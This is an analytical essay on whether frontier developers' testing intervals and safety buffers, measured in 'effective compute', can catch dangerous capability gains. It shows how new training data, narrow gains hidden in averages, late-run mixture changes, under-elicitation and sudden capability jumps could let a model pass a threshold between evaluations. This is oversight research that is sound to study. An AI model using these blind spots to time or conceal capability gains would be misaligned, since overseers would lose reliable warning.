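Researchers also disagree about how much of the gain comes from data. Patel and Han found that at 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements to public corpora were equivalent to a 12.0x increase in compute, and improvements to model recipes over the same length of time to a 3.7x increase. Ho suspects that data accounts for most of the progress at the frontier too. He cites the industry's move from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text, and the billions of dollars companies spend on data. Gundlach and colleagues put the contribution of data at 3x or less, but they took that figure from earlier studies, ran no experiments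 on data, and considered the figure too uncertain to include in their total.

Of the three, only Patel and Han varied the data and measured the result, so their finding deserves the most weight. But their largest run used about a millionth of the compute of a frontier model, and they suggest that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from both poor and good text. They also didn't study synthetic data. If data does account for most of the efficiency factor, the input reading becomes hard to use, because a developer would have to predict how much its new data will help before training on it.

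These rates determine how long an interval lasts. The training compute of frontier models has grown by 4x to 5x a year. If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x, so a 2x increase takes about 3 months, a 4x increase about 6 months and a 6x increase about 8 months. At that pace, Anthropic's two triggers from October 2024, a 4x increase or six months of post-training improvements, would be reached at almost the same time. If efficiency improves 10x a year, as Ho guesses, the three intervals shrink to 2.1, 4.3 and 5.5 months. Over his full range of 2x to 50x, a 4x interval could last from 3.0 to 7.2 months.

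### Whether one multiplier can describe a model

Effective compute calculations assume that an improvement is worth a fixed multiple of compute, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the multiple can depend on the scale of the run. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the standard design before it. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. They extrapolated that, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, switching to an early version of the Transformer was worth a 352-fold increase in compute. They chose that scale to represent 2023, based on the general trend among notable models, but the largest runs that year used far more compute.

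The scaling law explains how this happens. Suppose an old recipe has exponent a and a new one has a larger exponent a′, with the same irreducible loss. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function f(C), such that the new recipe with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old one with compute C. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain shows that:

f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − a/a′)

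If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If a is 0.05 and a′ is 0.06, the power is one-sixth, and the gain grows by a factor of 3.2 when compute grows a thousandfold. A developer that measured a 2x gain in a trial with a thousandth of the full run's compute would then get a 6.3x gain in the full run, which is more than any of the three companies' intervals. Better data could change the exponent in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test this, but they note that researchers generally expect datasets to influence the exponent.

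*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the matter as settled and rejects the usual model, in which capability equals an algorithmic factor times training compute. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms stop helping when there is too little compute to use them. Ho is rightly more cautious, because Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of at most 29 million weights and extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also acknowledge that better settings for the older designs might narrow the gap.

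The choice of baseline also matters. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, in which only some of the weights are active for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2x when measured against ordinary Transformers. A company that kept an old baseline with a low exponent would therefore record larger increases in effective compute and test more often than one that updated its baseline with each generation. Google and Anthropic did not specify the baseline recipe in their definitions.

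The input reading also multiplies separate gains, which can overstate the total. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the total gain was 7.9x, while the product of the individual gains was 21.7x. In Patel and Han's results, better data and better recipes together gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, while the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x multiply to 44x. The output reading avoids this error because it measures the finished model.

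Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also complicates the idea of effective compute. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. On the output reading, its effective compute is about 30 times its actual compute. Ho points out that the student benefits from a larger model that somebody has already trained, so simple distillation doesn't let a developer go beyond its best model. This is one of the easier cases for a testing schedule, since a developer that has tested the teacher has a fair idea of how capable the student can become.

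Differences between tasks are harder to deal with. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning on a carefully cleaned set of scientific and mathematical text raised effective compute about 5x on science and technology benchmarks and more than 67x on mathematics. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, gained more than 3,900x at that skill and nothing on many other language tasks. Such a model's effective compute can grow several thousandfold or not at all, depending on the test.

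Ho and colleagues' capability scale, which gives each model a single score, explained 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The exceptions showed specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a visual geography test that suited Google's Gemini models. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. Performance tends to rise together across tasks, and a single measure of effective compute can track that general rise. To track specific dangerous abilities, a developer would need a separate scaling curve for each, fitted to tests of that ability.

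## The argument for an interval plus a buffer, and how new data could break it

A testing interval limits how much a model can gain between two tests, but the model could still cross a capability threshold between them. Anthropic and Google therefore added a safety buffer to their intervals, so that the tests would give a warning while the model was still well short of the threshold. If the buffer is larger than the interval, at least one test must fall between the warning level and the threshold, and the developer can stop in time. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on assumptions about how capabilities grow and how well developers can measure them, and new training data can make several of those assumptions false.

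### The argument in five premises

Neither company wrote the argument out step by step, but their policies imply something like this, where r is the testing interval and b is the safety buffer:

1. A dangerous capability rises smoothly with effective compute.
2. The measure of effective compute registers every source of gain.
3. The tests bring out what the model can do.
4. The warning level lies at least b times below the capability threshold, measured in effective compute.
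5. The developer tests the model every time effective compute grows by a factor of r, and r is smaller than b.

No model, therefore, passes the threshold before a test has given a warning. Let T be the effective compute at which a model reaches the threshold. By premise 4, any test at or above T/b gives a warning, and earlier tests may too. A model that has just been tested without a warning must therefore be below T/b. Its next test comes when its effective compute has grown by a factor of r, to less than r × T/b, which is below T because r is smaller than b.

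Premises 2 and 3 connect this calculation to a real model. If the effective compute measure misses a gain, the next test comes later than it should. If the tests bring out too little of the model's capability, the warning comes late even when the test is on time.

The argument needs premise 1 because nobody knows T in advance. Developers have to estimate it from the scores of weaker models, which works only if those scores rise steadily enough to extrapolate. If developers knew T, they could set the warning level b times lower, and a sudden rise in capability at that level of effective compute would do no harm. New data can also reduce the training compute a model needs to reach the threshold. Effective compute should correct for this, so the argument depends heavily on premise 2 whenever the data changes.

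### How much room the buffer leaves

In the worst case, a test takes place just before the model reaches the warning level. Suppose the threshold is at 60 units of effective compute, so a 6x buffer puts the warning level at 10. A test at just under 10 gives no warning, and a 4x rule requires the next one at just under 40. That test gives the warning when the threshold is 1.5x away (60/40). In the best case, a test falls exactly at 10 and leaves the full 6x. A test at 20, halfway between 10 and 40 on a multiplicative scale, leaves 3x.

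| Interval and buffer | Room in the worst case | Room in the middle case |
|---|---|---|
| 2x interval, 6x buffer (hypothetical) | 3x | 4.2x |
| 4x interval, 6x buffer (Anthropic, 2023) | 1.5x | 3x |
| 6x interval, 6x buffer (Google, 2024) | None | 2.4x |

In its 2024 framework, Google planned to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It also planned warning tests that it was confident a model would set off before coming within one such interval of a threshold. Because this buffer equalled the testing interval, a model just short of the warning level at one test could reach the threshold as the next test fell due. Gains from compute and fine-tuning could also add up. A model that had gained 5x in effective compute and two months of fine-tuning since its last test would not be due for another test under either rule, yet its combined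 gain could be larger than a full interval of either kind.

Anthropic made its buffer larger than its interval so that training could continue safely during evaluations. That training already uses some of the 1.5x margin. In a run at a steady pace, compute grows in proportion to time, so a model that took 60 days to reach a test will have used 1.5x as much compute after another 30 days. A month of testing, Anthropic's later target for a comprehensive assessment, would use up the whole margin in that example.

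Tests that understate the model's abilities also use up part of the buffer. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the October 2024 revision, quotes the company's evaluation report on its Claude 3 model, in which staff expected that they had "substantially under-elicited capabilities". An Anthropic employee replied in the comments that the model was far enough from the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was low even with better elicitation. That is a reasonable answer for a model far below the threshold, but the buffer is meant for models close to it.

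These demands on the buffer multiply, so the guarantee holds in the worst case only if:

r × g × e × t < b

Here g is any gain in the tested domain that the measure of effective compute doesn't capture, e is the factor by which the tests understate the model's capabilities, and t is the factor by which effective compute grows during testing. With a 4x interval and a 6x buffer, g × e × t has to stay below 1.5. If effective compute grows by a quarter during testing and the tests understate the model by a factor of 1.1, an uncaptured gain of 1.09x from new data would bring the product to about 1.5. Even with perfect tests that take no time, an uncaptured gain of more than 1.5x can break the guarantee.

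### Four hypothetical changes of data

Suppose the last fully tested model had 10 units of effective compute, and a new corpus makes training compute twice as effective on every test. If the developer measures performance, the successor reaches 40 units of effective compute after 20 units of actual compute, and the 4x rule brings the test forward to that point, as intended.

If the developer instead calculates effective compute from inputs and hasn't allowed for the new corpus, it won't test the successor until it has used 40 units of actual compute. By then the model performs like a baseline model with 80. That is 8x the level at the last test, so a model that was just below the warning level at that test would already have passed the threshold.

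**An improvement in one field.** A narrow gain can almost vanish in an average. Suppose the developer tracks a weighted average of many datasets, as Anthropic planned to, and virology has a weight of 5%. A new corpus cuts the reducible loss on virology by 20% and changes nothing else. If every dataset started with the same reducible loss, the average falls by only 1%. With an exponent of 0.05, the scaling-law formula gives:

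- for the average, (1/0.99)²⁰ = 1.22x;
- for virology alone, (1/0.80)²⁰ = 87x.

The developer records a gain of 1.22x, far too small to trigger a test, although on virology the model now matches a baseline with 87 times the compute. Improvement in virology alone could not trigger the 4x rule in this example, because even if the model's reducible loss on virology fell to zero, the average would fall by only 5%, equivalent to a gain of 2.8x.

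The gap between the two figures depends heavily on the exponent, but it is larger than 1.5x for each of the exponents discussed earlier:

| Exponent a | Gain in the average | Gain in virology | Virology gain divided by average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.22x | 87x | 71x |
| 0.093 | 1.11x | 11x | 9.9x |
| 0.154 | 1.07x | 4.3x | 4.0x |

At an exponent of 0.05, a fall of about 2.1% in the reducible loss on virology would open a gap of 1.5x. Changing the training mixture can also hide a gain almost completely. If the extra virology text replaced other material, and reducible loss on everything else rose by 1%, the average loss would barely change and the developer would record a gain of 1.01x.

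The 87x figure describes how well the model predicts text about virology. A model could improve at that by learning names and facts without getting better at planning an experiment, so its dangerous capability might have grown much less. Still, the example shows that a developer can't infer safety in one field from a small change in the average. The developer could require a full test when any single dataset shows a 4x gain, but noisy measurements would then cause more false alarms.

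Suppose a developer tests a model after 30% of a run's compute, under a rule that requires another test once effective compute has grown 4x. The next test would be due at 120%, which the run never reaches. The developer then switches to a richer data mixture for the last tenth of the run. If this raises measured effective compute by a factor of at least 1.2, the total reaches 4x its level at the last test by the end of the run, and a new test is due. If the gain is narrow and the average hardly moves, no test is due.

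Because the buffer is 6x, the clean result at 30% of the run's compute shows only that the threshold is above 180%. An unregistered gain of 1.8x could therefore take the model past the threshold by the end of the run.

Such timing would be common. Under a 4x rule, the last test due in a run can fall anywhere from just over 25% of the run's compute to the end. If every point in that range is equally likely on a log scale, the test has about an 8% chance of falling in the last tenth of the compute. The chance is 15% under a 2x rule and 6% under a 6x rule.

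A capability jump can be larger than the buffer. Suppose a model has just been tested slightly below the warning level, and the developer continues training it on data that quickly raises its capability by the equivalent of 10x. The measure reflects the full gain and correctly triggers another test, but the buffer was only 6x, so the model is already past the threshold. The test can detect the crossing only after it has happened.

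A smaller jump can have the same effect if it comes late in the interval between tests. If effective compute has already grown 3.9x since a test just below the warning level, a sudden doubling takes the total to 7.8x, which exceeds the 6x buffer. The jump needed to exceed the buffer falls from more than 6x immediately after such a test to just over 1.5x immediately before the next.

This applies mainly when the data changes during a run or when a developer continues training an existing model. A new model trained from scratch on a better corpus starts with no capability and passes through all the lower levels of effective compute. The developer can still stop and test at 4x if it measures the model often enough during training, but even a smooth rise will look like a jump if it measures only the finished model.

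### What other checks would catch

Developers don't rely on the interval alone. The most obvious other protection is a test before release, which would examine the model after it has trained on all its new data, including a late-stage mixture. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* argues that, as models get closer to being dangerous, testing the final version before deployment would be better than relying on a test from the previous six months. It acknowledges that this delays deployment and gives companies a reason to rush.

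In reflections published before the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, Anthropic said its pre-deployment tests for biology, cybersecurity and autonomy covered frontier models that had reached 4x the compute of the last model tested. Under that condition, a release test can miss a sudden gain that comes before the 4x mark, just as the interval can. A release test without the condition would catch such a gain before customers had access to the model, provided that elicitation is good enough, but it would do nothing about theft or dangerous internal use before release.

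Developers also run automated benchmarks much more often than full evaluations. These can catch a broad gain within days, so a large jump is less likely to go unnoticed until the end of a run. But they may not cover the most important skills well. Anthropic found question-and-answer tests relatively easy to build and quick to run, but warned that their format may not reflect real-world risk. It found trials with human participants valuable for studying misuse, but slow. Frequent measurements of general ability are therefore more useful for timing tests than for detecting gains in narrow, practical skills.

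*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a related objection to a framework that uses Google DeepMind's terms for thresholds and early warning tests. The framework calls for a risk assessment at the first external deployment, or when a model shows meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Its benchmarks cover areas such as general capability, coding, reasoning and multilingual work. The assessors gave the company only 10% for the frequency of its evaluations. They argued that by the time anyone notices a jump, it may already be too large for the planned safeguards, and that a regular schedule would guarantee consistent measurement. This is a good reason to keep a fixed schedule alongside the benchmarks, though a fixed schedule can also miss a jump between tests.

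The third protection is the judgement of staff, who can order a test as soon as they change the data. This could catch the narrow gain and the late-stage gain, which the measure may barely register. But developers adjust their data all the time, and staff may not foresee what each change will do. A corpus chosen for one purpose may improve an ability nobody was thinking about.

The people who choose the training data also have to tell evaluators when it changes. In 2023, Anthropic planned to restrict knowledge of training techniques for models at its next level of danger to those who needed it, so that bad actors would find the techniques harder to copy. This is sensible for security, but evaluators might not learn of a change in the data unless the company counts them among those who need to know.

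### How a developer could know the size of its buffer

The calculations so far assume a 6x buffer. In practice, a developer has to design a warning test and show that a model would trigger it at least 6x before reaching the threshold.

A warning test can be an easier version of the dangerous task. In the comments on Anthropic's 2024 reflections, a staff member explained that the company used "red line" tests for the dangerous capability itself and "yellow line" tests that were simpler to build or run. In a test of autonomous replication, for example, the testers might leave out the step of registering a misspelled web address. A model that can do the full task should also be able to do the simpler one, so it is reasonable to expect the warning before the threshold. However, this doesn't show how much more compute a model needs to go from the simpler task to the full one, which could be 6x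 or 1.5x.

Tests with few tasks add uncertainty. One commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out that Anthropic's early autonomy test had only five tasks, apparently drawn from the same kind of task that defined the threshold. If a model's true success rate on such tasks is 50%, and the results are independent, it has a 50% chance of passing two or fewer of the five. The commenter suggested that Anthropic may have hoped to make the test more cautious by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten tries.

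A developer could instead set the warning level by extrapolating from test scores. Suppose a score rises by 10 points with every doubling of effective compute, and a score of 70 corresponds to the threshold. A 6x buffer is 2.6 doublings, so the developer sets the warning at 44. If the next models improve by 20 points per doubling, the 26 points between the warning and the threshold take only 1.3 doublings, and the buffer shrinks to about 2.5x. Because that is less than Anthropic's 4x interval, a model could go from below the warning level to above the threshold between two tests. New training data that suited the test could cause this faster improvement.

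Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in its first-year review of October 2024. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the 6x buffer. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", and that it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving more smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

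This admission makes premise 4 depend on premise 1. Anthropic had not measured the buffer with confidence, so it relied on smooth growth to make a large surprise unlikely. That was reasonable for models well below the thresholds, but it was a judgement about growth with scale. A smooth curve for models trained on similar data is weak evidence of what happens when the data changes.

Anthropic was also more cautious about smooth growth a few months earlier. In its reflections before the Seoul summit, it wrote that the scaling laws leading to dangerous capabilities would "ideally" be smooth, and that it hoped in the future to predict precisely how much more capable the next model would be in a given domain. In the same document, it wrote that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities, which made the properties of future models unusually hard to anticipate.

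Elicitation also makes the size of the buffer uncertain. Anthropic noted that there is no clear line between trying extremely hard to bring out a dangerous ability and training the model to have it. If testers fine-tune a model on a few thousand virology examples and its score rises, they may have revealed an existing ability or added a new one. The distance to the threshold therefore depends partly on how much training data the developer assumes an attacker could supply.

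### A mathematical model of late warnings

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) show how to calculate how late a warning might be when tests are imperfect. They place danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and rank tests by the level each can detect. A developer's estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test has detected. They assume that tests never detect abilities the model doesn't have, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

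The quality of the tests at each level is their sensitivity, k. If k is the same at every level, the chance that the estimate is at or below some level y is:

exp(−k × (true level − y))

This chance shrinks as the model moves further past y. When k is constant, the estimate soon settles at about 1/k below the true level on average, a shortfall that Bova and colleagues call the bias. They also calculate the lag, which is how far danger rises past a threshold before a test detects the crossing, assuming danger rises by 1 per time step.

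The basic example has a threshold at 5 and compares two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The results match sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. In a variation, evaluators lack the resources to build good tests for danger above 6, so the sensitivity there is reduced to 0.1.

| Set of tests | Expected lag, if detected | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| More sensitive, at all levels | 0.5 | Close to 0 |
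| Less sensitive, at all levels | 1.5 | Just under 0.1 |
| More sensitive, but poor above 6 | Just under 0.5 | About 0.1 |
| Less sensitive, but poor above 6 | 1.27 | 0.4 |

The lag is shorter in the last row than in the second, even though the tests are worse, because the average includes only detected crossings. In the last row, most detections come before danger reaches 6. The 40% chance of missing the crossing altogether matters more than the lag. If the threshold itself lies in the region with poor tests, that chance rises above 80% for both sets.

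The same formula gives the size of the safety buffer a developer needs. For a 95% chance of having detected the warning level by the time the true danger reaches the threshold of 5, the buffer must be ln(20)/k, or about 3/k. With a sensitivity of 2, the buffer is 1.5, so the developer can set the warning level at 3.5. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the buffer is 6, which is larger than the whole distance from 0 to the threshold. Weak tests can therefore make an adequate buffer impossible, however often the developer runs them.

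In their main simulations, Bova and colleagues also assume that repeating a test gives the same result, so when a model becomes more dangerous, only tests for the levels it has newly reached can provide new information. Under this assumption, a shorter interval lets the developer learn of a detectable change sooner, but the developer needs new tests to catch changes that the existing ones can't detect.

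A big jump caused by new data is easier to detect than a small one once a test takes place, but the developer finds out only after the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose danger leaps from 4 to 7, with the threshold still at 5. The chance that the tests miss the crossing is about 2% with a constant sensitivity of 2, and 37% with a constant sensitivity of 0.5. Both chances would be higher if danger had risen only to 6. If the tests are poor above 6, the estimate may also fail to show how far past the threshold the model has gone.

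Bova and colleagues recommend that evaluators divide limited resources between tests just above the current estimate and tests at the threshold. If evaluators run only the first kind, the underestimate keeps growing, and if they run only the second, they can't follow the trend towards the threshold and may be unprepared when it is reached. Bova and colleagues also warn that evaluators who rely too heavily on past trends can predict a sharp upturn in danger much too late, even if their earlier estimates were good. This risk applies directly to a developer that bases its buffer on rough predictions and past experience.

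Bova and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring developers to scale up in smaller steps if tests have repeatedly underestimated new models and a threshold is getting close. This would allow more time for testing, but limiting only compute wouldn't restrict what a developer could gain by changing its data.

The model is clearly limited as evidence. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real evaluations, and its single scale of danger can't represent an AI model that improves sharply in virology and hardly at all elsewhere. The model also doesn't establish how danger rises with compute. Bova and colleagues warn that if danger follows an S-shaped curve as general capability grows, staying low for a while and then rising steeply, the underestimate could grow quickly, perhaps without any sign in the test results beforehand.

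## Whether capabilities rise smoothly or suddenly

The argument for a testing interval starts from the premise that a dangerous capability rises smoothly with effective compute. But a capability might appear suddenly as a developer scales up an unchanged training recipe, or when the developer changes the training data without changing compute. The dispute over "emergent abilities" is about the first possibility, and experiments with data mixtures test the second.

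### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain scale score no better than chance and larger models do much better. They called these abilities emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the leaps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model's score can seem to jump even though the model is improving steadily. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%.

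This reply is less reassuring for safety than for science, because many dangerous tasks are all or nothing. A ten-step cyberattack, for example, fails if any step fails. The harm a model can do may therefore jump even when its underlying skills improve smoothly. Tracking success on each step does give developers earlier warning, because they can see the rate rising from 80% to 95%.

Better metrics don't remove every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Schaeffer's analysis, 8% of the datasets with the sharpest breakthroughs in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, still looked emergent. In 2024, Du and colleagues plotted abilities against pretraining loss instead of model size and found that performance on some stayed at chance until the loss fell below a particular value.

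If abilities appear suddenly at fixed values of the loss, a loss-based measure of effective compute has an advantage, because the jump would come at the same point on the scale for every training recipe. But the link between loss and ability depends on the data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that pretraining loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale, architecture, training settings and tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

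### How often trends hold on single tasks

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed a smooth, predictable relationship between a model's loss and its score. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

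Only the last of these patterns is the sudden rise that tests at set intervals would miss, so the remaining 61% isn't an estimate of how often capabilities jump. Some of the irregularity may come from the choice of models. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar. The trend was clearer in another set with a wider range of losses.

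The text used to measure the loss mattered too. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, models trained on two web corpora followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text. When they measured it on computer code, one corpus looked much better than the other. On CoQA, a test of questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which corpus looked better. A developer that changes its training data and estimates effective compute from a loss curve could therefore calculate a larger or smaller gain depending on which text it used to measure the loss.

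A clean trend in one project also did not guarantee the same trend in another. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one project and improved predictably in the other, although both trained models on some of the same corpora. The projects differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer choices. All of this evidence comes from these two projects, which may share biases, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods could make the trends more reliable. For now, a developer that wants to set a warning level by extrapolating test scores has to establish the trend for that test and check it again after changing the data.

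### Same recipe, different abilities

Most scaling curves use a single training run at each scale. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums, with 200 seeds at each size.

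At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned to do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average rose more gradually as the share of successful runs increased. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method can't fully explain the split.

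A developer that trains one model per scale would see only one draw from the distribution of outcomes at that scale. If 20% of runs learn a skill at one scale and 80% learn it at the next, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds. The developer would record a sudden jump, although the probability of learning the skill had risen steadily.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with half a billion weights. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

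- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero.
- With 10%, one group stayed near zero and the other scored 25% or more.
- With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or better.

Guessing gets 25% on a four-option exam, so the runs near zero had mainly failed to learn a modest skill, how to give a valid answer. The result still matters for measuring effective compute, because a developer using general training loss would have rated runs from both groups as nearly equal. The distribution of that loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, while loss on the MMLU questions was clustered.

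A test that finds nothing concerning in one model may therefore be weaker evidence about its successor than the testing schedule requires. A second training run with the same recipe and compute could produce a model with a skill the first one lacks, without any increase in effective compute. It is unclear how much this matters for frontier models. In the MMLU experiment, a model three times as large scored around or above chance in every run at the 10% mixture, so the random seed seems to matter most when a skill has only just become learnable. That could be the case for a model close to a warning level.

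### How sharp changes add up to a smooth average

A hypothetical test covers 1,000 separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. The skills appear at evenly spaced points over ten doublings of effective compute. The model gains about 100 skills with each doubling, so its average score rises by a steady 10 points per doubling, even though each skill appears all at once. If one of those skills supplies a missing step in making a weapon, gaining it raises the average by a tenth of a point.

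*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar explanation for how models recall facts. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers against bibliographic databases. Their main analysis covered 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. The quality of the references followed a smooth S-shaped curve that depended on the model's size and the number of scholarly works on the topic. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation overall, and 74% to 94% within individual model families.

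In Smith and colleagues' theory, each fact leaves a signal in the model that grows with the fact's frequency in the training data. The model recalls the fact only if this signal is stronger than the interference from everything else it has stored. Larger models have less interference, so they can recall rarer facts, and average recall rises gradually with model size. Smith and colleagues say their data is consistent with this theory but doesn't rule out other explanations.

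The cut-off for an individual fact may be gradual in practice. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy in citing papers improved over a nearly fourteenfold range, from papers with 90 citations to papers with 1,248, before recall became almost word for word. Some of this spread may come from using citations as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in the training data.

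### Thresholds in the training data

To find out whether data alone can produce a sharp change, researchers have to vary the data while keeping compute fixed. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) did this with a purely mathematical problem. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. The model received up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and a noisy output calculated from those inputs and the hidden list, and had to predict the output for each new set of inputs.

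A model trained on only a few hidden lists can do well by working out which of them fits the examples. To solve a new task, it has to infer the list from the examples alone, as ridge regression, a standard statistical method, does. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of lists but kept the training set at 128 million sequences, so greater variety took no extra compute.

The models' performance on new tasks began to exceed that of the familiar-list method above about 64 lists, and it improved gradually from there. The effect of further training changed sharply. Training on more sequences made the model rely more heavily on the familiar lists when there were up to 16,384 of them, but brought it closer to the general method when there were 32,768 or more. A curve fitted to the effect of extra compute on one side of this threshold would therefore have given the wrong forecast for the other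 side.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, ran an experiment closer to ordinary pretraining. They invented hundreds of thousands of people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. They wrote these facts out in varied sentences and mixed the biographies with ordinary web text. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "birthplace is", and checked whether it continued with the exact answer.

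The first experiment kept the mixture fixed and varied the model's size from 14 million to 410 million weights. Small models remembered almost none of the biographies. Above a critical size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was smaller when biographies made up more of the mixture.

Next they kept the size fixed and varied the biographies' share of the mixture:

| Model size | Number of biographies | Share of mixture | Training tokens | Accuracy |
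|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 320,000 | 10% to 25% | 32 billion | Near zero |
| 70 million | 320,000 | 20% | 512 billion | Near zero |
| 70 million | 320,000 | Above 30% | 32 billion | Improves steadily with the share |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 10% to 30% | 32 billion | Near zero |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 40% | 32 billion | 80% |

The second row is the most troubling for a compute-based schedule. The smaller model learned almost nothing about the biographies when it was trained for 16 times as long, with 16 times the compute, even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times. A 4x rule based on training compute would have required two tests during that training, and both would have found nothing. In the larger model, raising the biographies' share of the training data from 30% to 40% took accuracy from near zero to 80% with no extra compute. Gu and colleagues found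 the same kind of transition in the loss on the biographies, so it wasn't caused by scoring answers as simply right or wrong.

Discarding data could also help. A model with 410 million weights reached about 40% accuracy when it was trained on only 56.25% of the 1.28 million biographies, with each repeated more often. When the collection was 11% larger, at 62.5% of the biographies, each one appeared slightly less often. That was enough to cross the threshold, and accuracy fell back to near zero.

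Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of allocating limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and training favours whatever reduces the total loss most. Let M be the model's capacity, r the biographies' share of the mixture and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies. The web-text loss falls with capacity along a power law with exponent α and constant A. One more unit of capacity then reduces the total loss by:

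- r × p, if the model spends it on biographies;
- (1 − r) × A × α × M^(−α−1), if the model spends it on web text.

The value of using extra capacity for biographies stays constant until the model has stored them all. The value of using it for web text shrinks as the model grows, because the model learns the most useful patterns in web text first. A small model therefore uses all its capacity for web text. Once the model is large enough for the two values to be equal, any further capacity goes to the biographies until it has learned them all. Increasing r raises the value of the biographies, so the switch happens at a smaller model size.

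In this idealised account, the rise is sudden when the new facts need little capacity compared with the rest of the training data. If they need a tenth of the capacity already devoted to web text, a 10% increase in capacity takes the model from storing none of them to storing all of them. If capacity is proportional to the number of weights, and the developer increases weights and training tokens in equal proportion, that increase takes about 1.21x the compute, which is well within even a 2x testing interval.

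The theory also predicts how common a fact must be for a model to learn it. This threshold frequency should fall in proportion to M^(−(α+1)), where M is the model's size. Gu and colleagues calculated an exponent of 1.283 from the web-text loss and measured 1.152 directly, using a mixture with 1% biographies. Doubling the model's size therefore lets it learn facts 2.2 to 2.4 times as rare. A developer that doubles both weights and tokens uses four times the compute. So slightly more than doubling a small source's share of the mixture has about the same effect on whether the model learns its facts as a full 4x interval of extra compute.

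In principle, a developer that knew a fact's frequency in the training data and the relevant constants could predict the threshold at which a model would learn it. But trials on small models could badly mislead the developer. A new collection of biology papers might have no apparent effect on a small model but teach the full-sized model much of their content.

### Whether the thresholds carry over to large models

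The models in these experiments are tiny by frontier standards, but Gu and colleagues report similar transitions in larger models, with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights. They also tested three families of openly available models on facts of varying popularity, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often each fact appears in training data. Larger models could reliably answer questions about less popular subjects, and the popularity threshold fell with size roughly as the theory predicts, although the rate differed between families. That comparison didn't vary the training mixture, so it supports the relationship with size more than a sudden effect of data.

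In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. They trained models with 163 million weights on 1.1 billion tokens, of which between 0% and 1% were examples of the task. With 0.01% or less, the models ended up favouring a country for its position in the question. With 0.1%, they began to use the correct answer after about 2,500 training steps, and with 1% they did so within the first 1,000. The threshold lies between 0.01% and 0.1%, but this tenfold gap is too wide to show how sharp the threshold is.

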